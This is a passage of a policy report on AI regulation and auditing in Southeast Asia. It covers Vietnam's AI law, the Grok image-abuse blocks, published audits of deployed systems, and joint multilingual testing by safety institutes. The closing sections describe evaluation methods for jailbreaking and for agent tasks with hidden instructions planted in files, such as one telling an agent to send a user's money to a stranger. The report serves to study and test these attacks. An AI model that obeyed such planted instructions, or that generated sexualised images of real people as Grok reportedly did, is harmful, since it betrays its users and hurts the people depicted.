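Fines are the least developed part of Vietnam's system. An earlier draft of its AI law would have allowed fines based on a company's global revenue, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam's draft AI law racing toward regulation with EU inspirations*. The final law allows administrative sanctions and criminal prosecution but does not specify the amounts of fines. Decree 142 has no schedule of fines either, according to *Decree 142/2026/NĐ-CP AI Law Compliance* by AesirX, a compliance-software vendor.

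A separate draft decree for the digital technology industry would cap fines for organisations at 200 million dong, or about US$7,600, according to index.vn's *Draft regulation proposes maximum administrative fines of up to 200 million VND*. It is uncertain whether the decree will cover the AI law. If it does, the fine would matter little to a large foreign company. Europe's AI Act sets a ceiling of at least €15 million for developers of general-purpose models, roughly 2,000 times as much. The Vietnamese draft would also allow suspensions of up to 24 months, which a bank that had built its lending around one tool would fear far more than the fine.

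### The request for 18 more months

On 27 February 2026, two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium. CCIA (2026) pointed out that the implementing regulations were unfinished and that companies had little time to prepare. The law took effect on schedule, but it gave existing systems 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance. Decision 33 later set the same deadlines for the systems on its list.

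| When the system went into operation | Deadline |
| --- | --- |
| Before 15 August 2026, in healthcare, education or finance | 1 September 2027 |
| Before 15 August 2026, in another listed sector | 1 March 2027 |
| In the six months after 15 August 2026 | 1 March 2027 |

Listed systems thus have until at least March 2027 to meet the strict duties, and it is too early to judge how well Vietnam enforces them. The authorities can suspend an existing system sooner if it poses a risk of serious harm. Oddly, the timetable requires a loan tool launched in October 2026 to comply six months before one in use since 2024.

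The companies had a good argument about certification. Decree 142 took effect the day after the government issued it. In early June the portal had not opened, and companies were still waiting for the high-risk list and for guidance on assessment methods. Providers can't prepare for an assessment without knowing what it will cover. The European Union faced a similar problem, and Kashyap reports that it deferred some of its deadlines because the technical standards were not ready. The EU amended its AI Act on 8 July, according to Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

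The companies wanted substantive changes as well as more time. In May several industry groups wrote to the prime minister, asking that general-purpose AI not count as high- or medium-risk by default and that companies be free to use internationally recognised standards, according to BSA's *Vietnam* (2026). Accepting international standards would save a small regulator much work. A blanket exemption for general-purpose AI would be more worrying, because patients may ask a general chatbot the same questions they would ask a hospital's chatbot.

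A full 18-month moratorium, followed by the same transition periods, would have let hospitals and banks run their existing systems until March 2029 before complying. Kashyap also points out that a delay postpones only the AI-specific duties. Consumer law, data protection law and the terms of a bank's licence still apply, and the bank is free to test its AI tool now.

The case for delay is therefore strongest for certificates that no qualified assessor is ready to issue, and much weaker for duties that need no assessor, such as keeping logs or reporting a serious incident. Decree 142 requires providers and deployers to send a first report within 72 hours for urgent incidents and within five working days for others. A bank can meet these deadlines without waiting for a technical standard.

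### Malaysia's bill and Indonesia's regulations

Malaysia and Indonesia still have no general AI law. Gobind Singh Deo told Malaysia's parliament on 5 October that the AI Governance Bill would be a cross-sector framework complementing existing sectoral laws, Kashyap reports. Parliament should receive it in early 2027. Through the planned incident-reporting system, the government would learn about harm after it happens. Its ability to prevent harm depends largely on whether the bill lets a regulator demand a supplier's test results, or send MY-AISafe to test a system without the owner's consent.

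Indonesia has chosen to govern AI through two presidential regulations, one on an AI roadmap and the other on AI ethics. Fulcrum's *What is Shaping Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance Policies in Southeast Asia?*, from February 2026, predicted that the president would sign them early in the year. Both were still awaiting his signature in September, according to Kashyap. A presidential regulation is quicker to make than a statute because parliament doesn't vote on it, but it ranks below a statute and cannot create criminal penalties. The two regulations could still require every ministry to set rules for its own sector, which fits Indonesia's plan to rely on sectoral bodies for finance, education and healthcare.

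| | Vietnam | Malaysia | Indonesia |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instrument | AI law, decree and high-risk list | AI Governance Bill | Two presidential regulations |
| Latest known status | In force; strict duties phased in during 2027 | Due in parliament in early 2027 | Awaiting signature in September 2026 |
| Main approach | One law with three risk classes | One framework alongside sectoral laws | Guidance, with details left to sectors |

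Thailand's draft law would also let sectoral bodies decide which uses are high-risk, though Fulcrum found no clear timetable for passing it. An advantage of this approach is that a health regulator is more likely than a science ministry to consider AI uses related to dengue. The approach works badly for products that don't belong to any sector, such as the AI companions that worry Malaysia's government.

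Data protection authorities could fill part of the gap, because most AI products handle personal data. Fulcrum warns that their abilities vary widely across the region and that many would need more staff and money to supervise AI. Cambodia, Myanmar and Timor-Leste had not yet implemented a data protection law.

### Supervision by financial regulators

Financial regulators can already do much to oversee banks' use of AI without a new law. They license and inspect banks, and can act against one that manages its risks poorly. Singapore has built its approach to AI on such existing laws, together with voluntary guidance and testing tools (Russo, O'Connor and colleagues, *From dialogue to delivery*, 2026).

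The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, reviewed how selected banks managed AI in 2024 and then published good practices for the whole industry. Kashyap explains that a bank following them keeps track of what its AI systems do, tests them before and after launch, asks suppliers to report changes and keeps records for MAS to inspect. The guidance is formally voluntary, and MAS cannot fine a bank merely for departing from it. But MAS can consider the departure when it assesses the bank's risk and then scrutinise the bank more closely, which gives banks good reason to comply.

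Indonesia's financial regulator, Otoritas Jasa Keuangan (OJK), has also issued guidance on AI governance for banks. It could use its supervisory powers in the same way while the presidential regulations are pending. For example, OJK could give twenty banks the same 300 customer messages in Indonesian and Javanese, and ask each bank to return its chatbot's replies with its own marks for them. OJK's staff would need to re-mark only a sample to learn which chatbots gave bad advice and which banks had failed to notice. Learning which banks had missed bad advice would be especially useful, because OJK otherwise has to rely on each bank's own account of its tests.

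In April, Vietnam's central bank proposed stricter rules in a draft circular, which it expected to issue during 2026. The circular would make banks fully responsible for the safety of AI they buy from others, according to Baker McKenzie's *Vietnam draft circular on AI deployment in banking* (2026). Before launching an AI system, a bank would have to set readiness criteria, such as the model's accuracy. It would also have to arrange independent audits of outsourced AI and report serious incidents within 24 hours. Customers could demand that a person review an AI decision.

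For the loan tool in Da Nang, the circular could matter more than the AI law. Even if a credit officer's approval took the tool off the national list, the bank would still have to monitor it, check it for bias and answer for the Singaporean supplier's mistakes. The central bank already has inspectors who visit banks. They would need training, but the government would not have to set up a new authority first.

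Supervisors can copy this approach only where organisations using AI fear losing a licence. A private hospital with that fear will probably answer a health ministry's questions. A start-up selling a tutoring app that needs no licence has less reason to cooperate. A state hospital may be supervised by the same ministry that bought its chatbot.

### Contracts and public purchasing

A contract can bind a foreign supplier that local law does not cover. Kashyap recommends that banks and hospitals ask for advance notice of model updates, incident reports by a fixed deadline, cooperation with inspectors and the right to suspend use. He also wants the supplier to tell them what the model is for, where it fails and which tests support these statements. They could use the documentation template in the EU's voluntary code, although it covers only general-purpose models.

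Kashyap is right that a hospital should run local tests, though he slightly overstates his case in writing that results on English data reveal nothing about how a model reads Thai medical notes. On MultiJail, several leading models were about as safe in Javanese as in English, but a hospital can't know in advance whether its own model is one of them.

A hospital that buys a chatbot often signs only with a local contractor. The contractor can promise to announce its own changes to the chatbot's instructions, but it cannot guarantee 30 days' notice of a change to the model unless the developer has promised it that notice. A sensible hospital would ask to see the contractor's terms with the developer and keep the right to end its own contract without a penalty if the model changes unexpectedly.

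A district hospital has little bargaining power and will usually have to accept the supplier's standard terms. A health ministry that buys one chatbot for 100 hospitals can negotiate better ones. It also pays for the local test only once, so a $31,100 study would cost about $311 per hospital. The ministry could withhold part of the price until the chatbot passed the test, and require the contract to let anyone it appoints test the system and publish the results.

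If the supplier refuses, Kashyap advises the buyer to test more, narrow the use or decline to rely on the system. The supplier may be protecting a trade secret, so refusal alone does not show that a model is dangerous. A hospital could accept such a model for booking appointments but reject it for advice on symptoms.

Under Vietnam's AI law, a state agency that uses a high-risk system, or one with a significant effect on human rights, social equality or public interests, must write an impact assessment and generally publish it. Officials remain responsible for decisions they make with AI. A public hospital's chatbot might need an assessment even though it is not on the high-risk list. If published, the assessment could be the first document to show patients which risks the hospital had considered.

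Public purchasing can also weaken oversight, because governments often buy AI to show progress. Malaysia's government could have demanded results of safety tests in Malay from suppliers when it offered premium AI tools to 100,000 young people. Once a minister has announced such a programme, officials will find it much harder to report that the product failed a test.

### Blocking Grok

Regulators cannot rely on contracts or bank inspectors when people use a foreign service directly. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to undress people in photographs. It produced sexualised images of real women and of some children, and posted many of them publicly. Most victims had never used Grok, and no intermediary such as a bank or hospital was involved that a regulator could question.

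Before Malaysia blocked Grok, its communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI demanding effective safeguards. It found their replies inadequate because they relied mainly on users to report abuse. Indonesia became the first country to block Grok on 10 January 2026. Malaysia followed a day later and the Philippines within a week.

Meanwhile, the company limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. It also promised to block the generation of such images where they are illegal. The Southeast Asian blocks probably added to the pressure, but regulators in Britain and California opened investigations in the same week, so it is hard to say how much difference the blocks made.

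All three countries quickly restored access to Grok. The Philippines announced on 21 January that it would do so after xAI agreed to remove Grok's image-manipulation tools there. Malaysia lifted its restriction on 23 January, saying that X had added safety measures. Indonesia conditionally restored access on 1 February, after X sent a letter setting out planned improvements, and warned that it would block Grok again if it found further violations.

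All three governments promised to keep monitoring the service. They may have tested it themselves, but their announcements gave no number of attempts or failure rate, so the public could not judge whether the fix had worked. Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain tried Grok in January, after the company announced its new limits, and it still produced sexualised images in most of their attempts. Their results don't show what a user in Jakarta would have got, because the company had promised different limits in different countries.

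The regulator could have settled much of this with a modest test. As in the test of image tools suggested earlier for Thailand, it could have used photographs of consenting adults, asking for sexualised versions in Malay, Indonesian, Filipino and English. It would have needed free and paid accounts, and should have tested both X and Grok's separate app, because a fix to one may not apply to the other. To be 95% confident that fewer than one request in 1,000 succeeds, testers need about 3,000 representative requests, none of which produces such an image. Software could send most of them within a few days. Testing with pictures of children could itself be a crime, so police specialists would have to do that part.

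People in Malaysia could also get around the block with a virtual private network or by changing a network setting, as a reply from Grok's own account on X to one user pointed out. Nor does a block stop people from using an open-weight image model they have already downloaded. It still sharply reduces casual use, and casual users had caused much of the harm in this case.

How much a block harms people other than the supplier depends on what the service does. In 2022 Indonesia blocked PayPal for failing to register with the government, then had to reopen it within days so that people could withdraw their money. Few Indonesians depended on Grok in that way. If the government blocked a developer whose model ran the chatbots of fifty hospitals, all fifty hospitals would lose their chatbots at once. A regulator that might one day block such a developer should require hospitals to keep a second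 model ready, and should test that model too.

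## Audits of AI systems already in use

Malaysia, Indonesia and the Philippines all restored access to Grok without publishing a test showing that the fix worked. More generally, outsiders have published very few examinations of the AI systems that poorer countries already use, and one recent count includes none from Southeast Asia.

### How few audits anyone has published

In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) looked for second- and third-party audits done over the past decade on AI systems in Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. They found fewer than twenty, or roughly ten to fifteen by the strictest definition, although Latin American governments alone use at least 234 known algorithms. They found no fully published audit in Southeast Asia, sub-Saharan Africa or the Caribbean. They wrote the paper for the Eticas Foundation, whose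 commercial sister organisation sells audits.

To count as an audit, a study had to be independent and had to document the training data, behaviour or effects of one system in use or close to being used. Journalism, advocacy, lists of government algorithms and ratings of a country's readiness for AI did not count.

These rules leave some cases unclear. Galdon Clavell and Magaard include three Indian studies of face- and speech-recognition services that any company can buy, although none examined a particular public system. They leave out more than a dozen short assessments by a Chilean university and thirteen of their own, which would bring the total well above twenty. The count is good evidence that published audits are rare, but the exact number depends on which studies are included.

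The search also missed relevant studies of software for detecting tuberculosis in chest X-rays. *Independent evaluation of 12 artificial intelligence solutions for the detection of tuberculosis* (Codlin, Dao and colleagues, 2021) involved staff from Pham Ngoc Thach Hospital in Ho Chi Minh City and the National Lung Hospital in Hanoi. If the Indian tests of commercial services count, so should this evaluation and a South African study of commercial tuberculosis software, *Computer-aided detection of tuberculosis from chest radiographs* (Qin, Van der Walt and colleagues, 2024).

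*Computer-Aided Detection for Chest Radiography to Improve the Quality of Tuberculosis Diagnosis* (Innes, Martinez and colleagues, 2023) studied such software in Vietnam's district health facilities. This is closer to an audit of a system in use, but less clearly independent. Staff of the American aid agency USAID and of FHI 360, a non-profit that runs health programmes, co-wrote the study, and both organisations may have wanted the software to succeed. In Malaysia, health ministry researchers published a plan to test two X-ray products on Malaysian patients, *Evaluation of 2 Artificial Intelligence Software for Chest X-Ray Screening* (Mohd Hisham, Lodz and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the country had no such evaluation yet.

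Southeast Asia therefore has some outside evaluations of medical software. Published audits of systems that help decide who gets a loan, a welfare payment or a visit from the police are harder to find. The test of Kasikornbank's chatbot described earlier comes fairly close, but the bank commissioned it, and the source is a press article rather than a full report. Other studies may have escaped notice because hospital statisticians who check a product seldom call the result an algorithmic audit.

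### A child-welfare model with a score of 0.94

In 2019 and 2020, Eticas audited a model that a Latin American government used to find children at risk. A confidentiality agreement prevents Eticas from naming the country. Because the international institution that had funded the model prompted the audit, the auditors had unusually broad access to data. The model drew on 280 variables from sources such as school and criminal records, and scored 3.9 million children. Each month, childhood offices in pilot municipalities received a list of children to look at first, and the system suggested an alert for those in the top 5% of scores.

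The developers had to choose a recorded event to stand for "risk", because no database lists every child who is neglected or abused. They tried five and picked entry into a protection programme that separates a child from the family. According to Galdon Clavell and Magaard, they chose it because the model could predict it best, although other events may have been closer to the harm the government wanted to prevent. When the agency never heard about a child's abuse, the data contained no separation, and the model learned to give similar children low scores.

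About 3 in 1,000 children were separated from their families. The system's headline result was an "area under the ROC curve" of 0.94. The ROC curve shows, for every possible alert threshold, what share of the real cases the model would catch and what share of the other children it would wrongly flag. The area under it has a simpler meaning:

area under the curve = probability that a child who was separated has a higher score than a child who was not

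The two children are picked at random, one from each group. A coin toss would score 0.5 and a perfect model 1. A score of 0.94 means that the model ranks 94% of such pairs correctly. It doesn't measure the share of alerts that are right or the share of cases that the model finds.

A caseworker sees only the alerts, so the more useful measure is the detection rate at the threshold that the offices use:

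detection rate = separated children whom the model flagged / all separated children

This was 73%, so the model missed about one in four. The table applies these rates to 100,000 children, with exactly 5% flagged. Eticas did not report these counts, which are calculated from the published rates as an illustration.

| | Separated | Not separated | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 219 | 4,781 | 5,000 |
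| Not flagged | 81 | 94,919 | 95,000 |
| Total | 300 | 99,700 | 100,000 |

Only about one alert in 23 concerns a child who was separated. The list is still far better than chance, since 5,000 children picked at random would include about 15 of the 300. An office with enough staff to visit everyone on the list could do a lot of good, but it would miss 81 serious cases if it stopped looking into teachers' reports about unflagged children. Overall accuracy is a useless measure here, because a model that flagged nobody would be correct for about 99.7% of the children.

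The 0.94 does not depend on how rare the event is, because the measure compares one child from each group, whatever the groups' sizes. Galdon Clavell and Magaard are therefore not quite right that rarity inflates it. Rarity does affect the share of alerts that are correct, which the headline score does not measure.

Eticas also found that the model predicted high risk more often for indigenous children than for others, even though the developers had removed indigenous status from the data. Other variables probably carried the same information. Citizens were 1.62 times as likely as foreign children to get a high-risk prediction, perhaps because many migrant children had no national identity number and were missing from the records. A child whose relative had once dealt with the protection agency was almost nine times as likely to get a high-risk prediction. An auditor can use these ratios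 to decide what to examine next, but they don't prove that the model was wrong about any group, because the true risks may differ too.

The developers left children aged 16 and 17, and children without information about their parents, out of both training and testing. The system still scored these children every month, although nobody knew how well it worked for them.

Eticas delivered its report in March 2020, and the institutions that commissioned it never published it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't know whether anyone followed the recommendations, and assume the system is still running.

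A social welfare ministry in Manila or Jakarta could repeat the main calculation on a similar tool with three columns of data: each child's score, whether the system raised an alert, and what happened later. The ministry would need a statistician and a secure computer, but not access to the model's weights. It would also need the records of unflagged children, because a file containing only alerts would leave out missed cases like the 81 described above.

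### An audit that readers could check

The Inter-American Development Bank, which lends to Latin American governments, commissioned and published an audit of Robot Laura, a Brazilian system that warns hospital staff when a patient may be getting worse. The system uses the patient's last five sets of vital signs, such as blood pressure and oxygen levels, to predict whether the patient will die in hospital. For the audit, Eticas analysed 2,874 patient records supplied by the developer and interviewed developers and clinical staff. Two researchers carried out the work with advice from a university specialist, according to the bank's *Robô Laura* (2021). The bank wrote on its blog that the developer took part voluntarily.

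Eticas and the bank agreed on a narrow scope for the audit, which looked for bias only by age and sex. The pandemic also limited fieldwork. Robot Laura predicted 818 deaths among adults, and 398 of those patients died. About half of its warnings were therefore right, compared with one in 23 for the child-welfare model. Yet an earlier study of machine-learning methods for Robot Laura had reported an area under the curve of 0.96, hardly better than the child-welfare model's 0.94. Much of the difference in correct warnings comes from how common the predicted event is, since about 15% of the hospital patients died. The alert threshold the hospitals chose also affects the share of warnings that are right.

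Eticas concluded that the system tended to underestimate the danger to women aged 18 to 39 and recommended warning hospitals about this. The published tables give that conclusion little support.

| Patients aged 18 to 39 | Women | Men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients | 217 | 143 |
| Deaths | 12 | 20 |
| Deaths the system missed | 1 | 1 |
| Deaths predicted | 28 | 28 |
| Predictions that were right | 11 | 19 |

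The system missed one of the 12 deaths among the women (8.3%) and one of the 20 among the men (5%). With so few deaths, the true miss rate for women could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to 38%. The lower share of correct predictions for women suggests that the system overestimated their risk, although the auditors concluded the opposite. The system predicted more than twice as many deaths among young women as occurred, so its errors for them were mostly false alarms.

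A hospital that followed the recommendation might have wasted some effort but probably wouldn't have hurt anyone. More importantly, any reader can find the problem with a calculator because the bank published the counts. Outsiders can't check the child-welfare audit this way. A ministry that commissions its own audit should require tables that show the number of people behind every percentage.

### Thirteen lighter assessments

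Between 2022 and 2026, Eticas also assessed thirteen AI projects in Africa and Asia with GIZ, the German development agency. The projects included a landslide warning system in Rwanda, a tool that estimates coffee yields in Uganda and a chatbot for government services in Kenya. The project teams shared documents, code and data, then discussed the risks with Eticas and local specialists. Galdon Clavell and Magaard call these assessments "light-touch" and do not count them as audits.

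The only project in Southeast Asia was Indonesian. It organised volunteers in coastal communities to collect data for AI models that local developers would build and release for free. Galdon Clavell and Magaard don't report what the assessment found. A review done before the models are built can't show how well they will work, but it can help in other ways, for instance by checking whether the volunteers come only from villages with good mobile coverage.

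Faults are easier to fix when reviews find them early. For the Ugandan coffee tool, Eticas recommended including more women in the training data and removing farmers' identities before releasing any of it. A platform that gives farming advice in Kenya and India had been carefully tested for accuracy, but it had no organised defence against users who enter instructions to override its rules, and no plan for handling AI incidents.

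Teams that fixed such problems received no certificate and no advantage when they applied for more funding. GIZ and Eticas published their method, so an Indonesian university could use its questions on another project without paying to design them, though it would still have to persuade the project's owner to share the files.

### The university audit that nobody commissioned

In April 2018 the governor of Salta, in northern Argentina, said on television that AI could name girls who were 86% "predestined" to become pregnant as teenagers, five or six years in advance. The province had developed the system with Microsoft. Its data came from a survey of poor districts in the provincial capital that reached just under 300,000 people, including 12,692 girls and young women aged 10 to 19, according to Pedace, Schleider and Balmaceda (2023), in *Inteligencia artificial y sesgos* ("Artificial intelligence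 and biases").

Journalists linked the governor's claim to a technical document that a Microsoft employee had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub. The applied AI laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires published a critique of the document. An English translation, *About the automatic prediction of teenage pregnancies* (2019), is in the AI Incident Database. *Predictive puericulture in Argentina* (Hagerty, Aranda and Jemio, 2023) dates the original critique to July 2018, three months after the broadcast.

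Few of the girls in the data had been pregnant, so the developer created extra records by copying theirs with small changes, which is a normal technique. The laboratory's main finding was that the developer did this before splitting the records at random into a training set and a test set, so near-copies of the same girl's record ended up in both.

Suppose the developer made nine near-copies of each record and put 70% of all the records into the training set. The chance that a test record had no near-copy in the training set would be 0.3 to the ninth power, or about 1 in 50,000. A model could then do very well on the test by memorising the training records, but fail with a girl whose data was not among them. The laboratory concluded that the system's true accuracy could not be known.

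The data were also unsuitable for predicting pregnancies five years ahead. The survey recorded whether a girl was or had been pregnant, along with her current circumstances, but the developer would have needed information from five years before the pregnancy. A pregnancy can itself change the survey answers, for instance by adding a baby to the household. The laboratory also doubted that the records were complete, because families often hide teenage pregnancies.

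The laboratory's researchers needed no commission, no special access and hardly any computing power. Statisticians in Bangkok, Hanoi or Manila could do the same work if a supplier had posted its methods online, but few do. The laboratory never examined the running system, and the province may have used a different version from the one described in the document.

The critique had little visible effect on the government. That September, a report by the World Wide Web Foundation, a non-profit, drew on the critique and urged the province to publish a technical account of the system and document its impact. The ministry in charge did neither, according to Hagerty and colleagues. Judged by the three conditions for independence, the laboratory was free to choose its method and publish, but it couldn't test the system itself and had no standing arrangement to check later versions.

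### Whether paying for audits would create auditors

Galdon Clavell and Magaard conclude that the main thing lacking is demand backed by funding, and that skills will follow once somebody pays for them. Each of their own audits and assessments happened because a development bank, aid agency or United Nations programme chose to fund it. Small teams did the work on modest budgets with public methods, so the two authors think neither cost nor technical difficulty explains why audits are so rare. They point out that American securities laws created much of the modern financial audit profession in the 1930s.

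They propose that funders make independent evaluation a condition of every grant or loan for an AI system, and pay for it from the project's budget. The contract should guarantee, before anyone knows the results, that they will be published. Funders should also pay for test materials that work with any company's model, and for building up evaluators in the countries where the systems are used.

Audits would take only a small share of existing funding. Galdon Clavell and Magaard put dedicated funding for AI in development at $350 million to $600 million a year, most of it from about a dozen institutions. If those institutions spent 1% of it on audits at $50,000 each, an assumed price somewhat above that of the $31,100 language test, they could pay for 70 to 120 audits a year, several times the number that Galdon Clavell and Magaard found for a whole decade.

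Eticas would be well placed to win some of that work. The paper discloses Eticas's commercial practice and Galdon Clavell's position as president of an international association of algorithmic auditors. These interests are a reason to look closely at the evidence, which is too weak to support the argument. Eticas's own teams supplied the expertise for its audits, so these cases show that money can bring in auditors from abroad, but not that it produces auditors in the country that needs them. Galdon Clavell and Magaard also explain that such work is cheap for Eticas because it has done several hundred audits and assessments. A new team in Vientiane would lack that experience and therefore lack capacity.

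The tuberculosis studies are better evidence for their view. Outside groups, including McGill University and the Stop TB Partnership, tested X-ray software to help the World Health Organization decide whether to recommend it, according to *Economic analysis of different throughput scenarios and implementation strategies*. In September 2021 the partnership's purchasing catalogue included two such products, one of which had been in that review. A large buyer or an influential guideline gives people a reason to test, and some of the resulting research involved staff at Vietnamese and South African institutions. But lung hospitals already had X-rays, specialists and laboratory tests that could confirm who had the disease, while no Thai hospital has a comparable store of chatbot conversations labelled by doctors.

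Demand can also produce poor audits. New York City requires bias audits of hiring tools, but fewer than 5% of the employers covered by the rule published one, according to a study that Galdon Clavell and Magaard cite. Vietnam will be a more relevant test in 2027, when its legal duties start to create paying customers for assessors, though very few assessors exist there yet. On Adan and colleagues' view, money does little for independence if the funder also controls the tests.

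Funders have their own reasons to withhold audit findings. The institution that prompted the child-welfare audit had paid for the model, so a damning report would have embarrassed both it and the government. The duty to publish is therefore the most valuable part of the proposal. It would work best if a third party, such as a university, held the report and released it after a fixed period, say 60 days, with personal data removed.

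Development funders could have real influence over a welfare system in Cambodia, Laos or Timor-Leste, where foreign aid pays for many public projects. They have much less influence over a Malaysian bank or a private hospital in Bangkok, where the demand for audits would have to come from a financial regulator, a health insurer or the government's own purchasing rules. Galdon Clavell and Magaard recommend the same conditions for public contracts.

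A funder could deal with the shortage of auditors by paying for two audits instead of one. An experienced foreign firm could lead the first audit of a benefits system in Cambodia, for example, with two statisticians from a Phnom Penh university working on it full-time. The university would lead the second a year later, using the same code and the new year's records, and the firm would only review the results. If the second audit was late or full of errors, the funder would know that money alone had not been enough.

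### What these audits leave to safety institutes

None of these audits provides much evidence about the gravest risks from frontier models, because records of past harm can't reveal a dangerous ability that nobody has used yet. Galdon Clavell and Magaard argue that evaluators should study a system's impact on people, which mostly requires attention to outcomes rather than access to model weights. Their approach therefore suits a loan tool better than a frontier model.

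They also criticize AI safety institutes, which they say have no mandate to examine systems already in use. Several institutes' official descriptions are broader. When the British government launched its institute in 2023, it promised to test frontier models before and after release for harms ranging from bias and misinformation to loss of control. Singapore's institute includes safe deployment and assurance among its research areas. Malaysia's minister described MY-AISafe's job as testing and assessing safety risks, without limiting it to frontier models.

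In practice the criticism is closer to the truth. In 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said it would not focus on bias. The institutes' best-known work is also on models, and testing a released model is different from auditing the welfare office that uses it. Galdon Clavell and Magaard make a smaller mistake in treating the *International AI Safety Report* as the work of the institutes' international network, since a separate panel of experts writes it.

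MY-AISafe is new enough to divide its time differently. Its staff could spend most of the first year auditing two or three systems that Malaysian ministries already use, because they can get the records and the results would matter to local people. They could learn more about frontier models by working with institutes that already have access to them.

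## Joint testing by national institutes

In a joint test, institutes from several countries examine the same models and divide up the work. A newcomer such as MY-AISafe could learn a lot by taking part. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in November 2024, runs the best-known joint tests. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. Kenya is the only middle-income member, and Singapore is the only one from Southeast Asia.

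Until late 2025 the group called itself the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after talks in San Diego, when Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name suits the network's work, since it has mostly produced advice on how to test models.

### How the institutes divide the work

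The network's second exercise, from February to June 2025, is a good guide to what a new member would be asked to do. The institutes tested five kinds of harm: violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy breaches, intellectual property violations, and "jailbreaking", or tricking a model into ignoring its rules. They translated 699 existing English prompts into nine languages, often by machine, and native speakers checked the results. For some languages, they translated only part of the set.

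Singapore's institute sent the prompts to Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B and had a third model judge the replies. It then gave each institute the replies in its own languages and a guide to marking them. People marked whether each reply was acceptable and whether it was a refusal, and explained any disagreement with the judge model. Singapore's institute analysed the combined results, and the institutes wrote most of the sections on individual languages, according to *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*.

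Few institutes could find native speakers of Farsi, Telugu and Kiswahili on their own, so sharing the work makes sense. But most participants saw only replies that Singapore had collected. Japan and Australia also ran the Japanese and Mandarin prompts themselves, which gave Singapore a check on its own results.

### The three exercises

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes has published three exercises. Its *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the pilot as a "proof-of-concept" run before the members' first meeting, in San Francisco. Adan and colleagues report that the American institute ran an exam-style test in 14 languages and that the model did much better in English than in Yoruba or Swahili.

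| | November 2024 | February to June 2025 | July 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leads | United States, United Kingdom, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, United Kingdom | Singapore and United Kingdom |
| Subject | General ability | Harmful replies; cybersecurity | Agents: fraud, leaks of private data, cybersecurity |
| Models | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B for harmful replies | Two unnamed models for fraud and leaks, two for cybersecurity |
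| Languages | 14 in one test | Ten, including Malay | Nine, none from Southeast Asia |
| Size | Three benchmarks | Up to 699 prompts per language | 156 fraud and leak tasks per language; 119 cybersecurity tasks |

These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. In the second exercise, people judged 85.1% of one model's replies acceptable and 73.7% of the other's. Safeguards were usually slightly weaker in other languages than in English, and they were weakest against jailbreaking. At least one model handled only about half of the jailbreaking prompts acceptably in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili.

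The translation problems are likely to be more useful to a new tester. Singapore's institute, which wrote the section on Malay, found that one prompt asked for the word "Hello" in Spanish, but the Malay version had changed it to "Helo". The model refused to translate it because "Helo" is not an English word. Another prompt asked in English how to "forge" handwriting, but the Malay version used *menyalin*, "copy". A helpful answer about copying handwriting may be harmless, so a tester who scored it by the English standard could wrongly record a safety failure.

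The models also switched from Malay into Indonesian, English and Japanese. Singapore suggested ending prompts with a request to reply in Malay. This would make the replies easier to compare. But few users would add such a request, so a test of a public chatbot should probably leave it out.

### Testing agents on fraud and leaks

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which agents had simulated tools for actions such as reading files or sending money. Some tasks were openly harmful, such as creating a fake identity and using it to apply for a US social security number. Others were harmless but led the agent to a file containing a hidden instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. A third kind required care, such as posting a list of tweets when one contained a password.

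The larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average across the nine languages, and the smaller one passed 23%. These figures reflect both safety and the ability to complete tasks, since an agent also failed the test if it couldn't complete a harmless task because it couldn't use a tool. In English, the agents failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks.

Poor ability can also make a model look safer than it is. Canada's institute noticed that agents that agreed to a harmful request often completed it in English but only partly in Farsi, because they struggled to use the tools. It expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as they get better at the language. The same could happen in Khmer or Lao, so testers working in those languages should record whether an agent refused a harmful task or tried and failed.

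### How the automated judges failed

In the second exercise, the AI judge disagreed with people on more than 5% of replies in six of the ten languages. Disagreement was highest in Japanese (18.9%) and Telugu (15.0%). It occurred most often when a reply opened with a warning but then gave harmful information, and the judge accepted the reply because of the warning. In Kiswahili, the judge failed to recognise a reply beginning "Samahani, siwezi" ("Sorry, I can't") as a refusal.

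The judge and the human markers may have disagreed more often than the results showed. Japan's institute noted that the people marking replies could see the judge's verdicts, which may have influenced them. For the third exercise, Singapore kept the verdicts off the main marking sheet and used two judges. They disagreed with people on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and did worst in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The change to the marking sheet explains at most part of the increase, because agents' work is also harder to judge than a single reply.

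A judge can also be right on average but get nearly all the important cases wrong. Japan's staff marked the English results and compared their marks with those of one judge. The table converts their percentages for one of the agents into numbers of tasks.

| Type of task | Tasks | Passes according to people | Passes according to the judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful request | 93 | 46 | 61 |
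| Harmless request with a hidden malicious instruction | 38 | 25 | 10 |
| Harmless request that needs care | 25 | 17 | 17 |
| Total | 156 | 88 | 88 |

The totals are identical, but the judge was much too lenient with harmful requests and much too strict about hidden instructions. If the human marks were right, the judge must have been wrong about at least 30 of the 156 tasks. An institute that compared only the totals would have trusted this judge, so institutes should compare the marks task by task, and separately for each type of task.

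Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. In the second exercise, four Korean reviewers often disagreed with one another, and some changed their minds when they saw the same reply again. The institutes recommended clearer rules for borderline cases and more than two labels.

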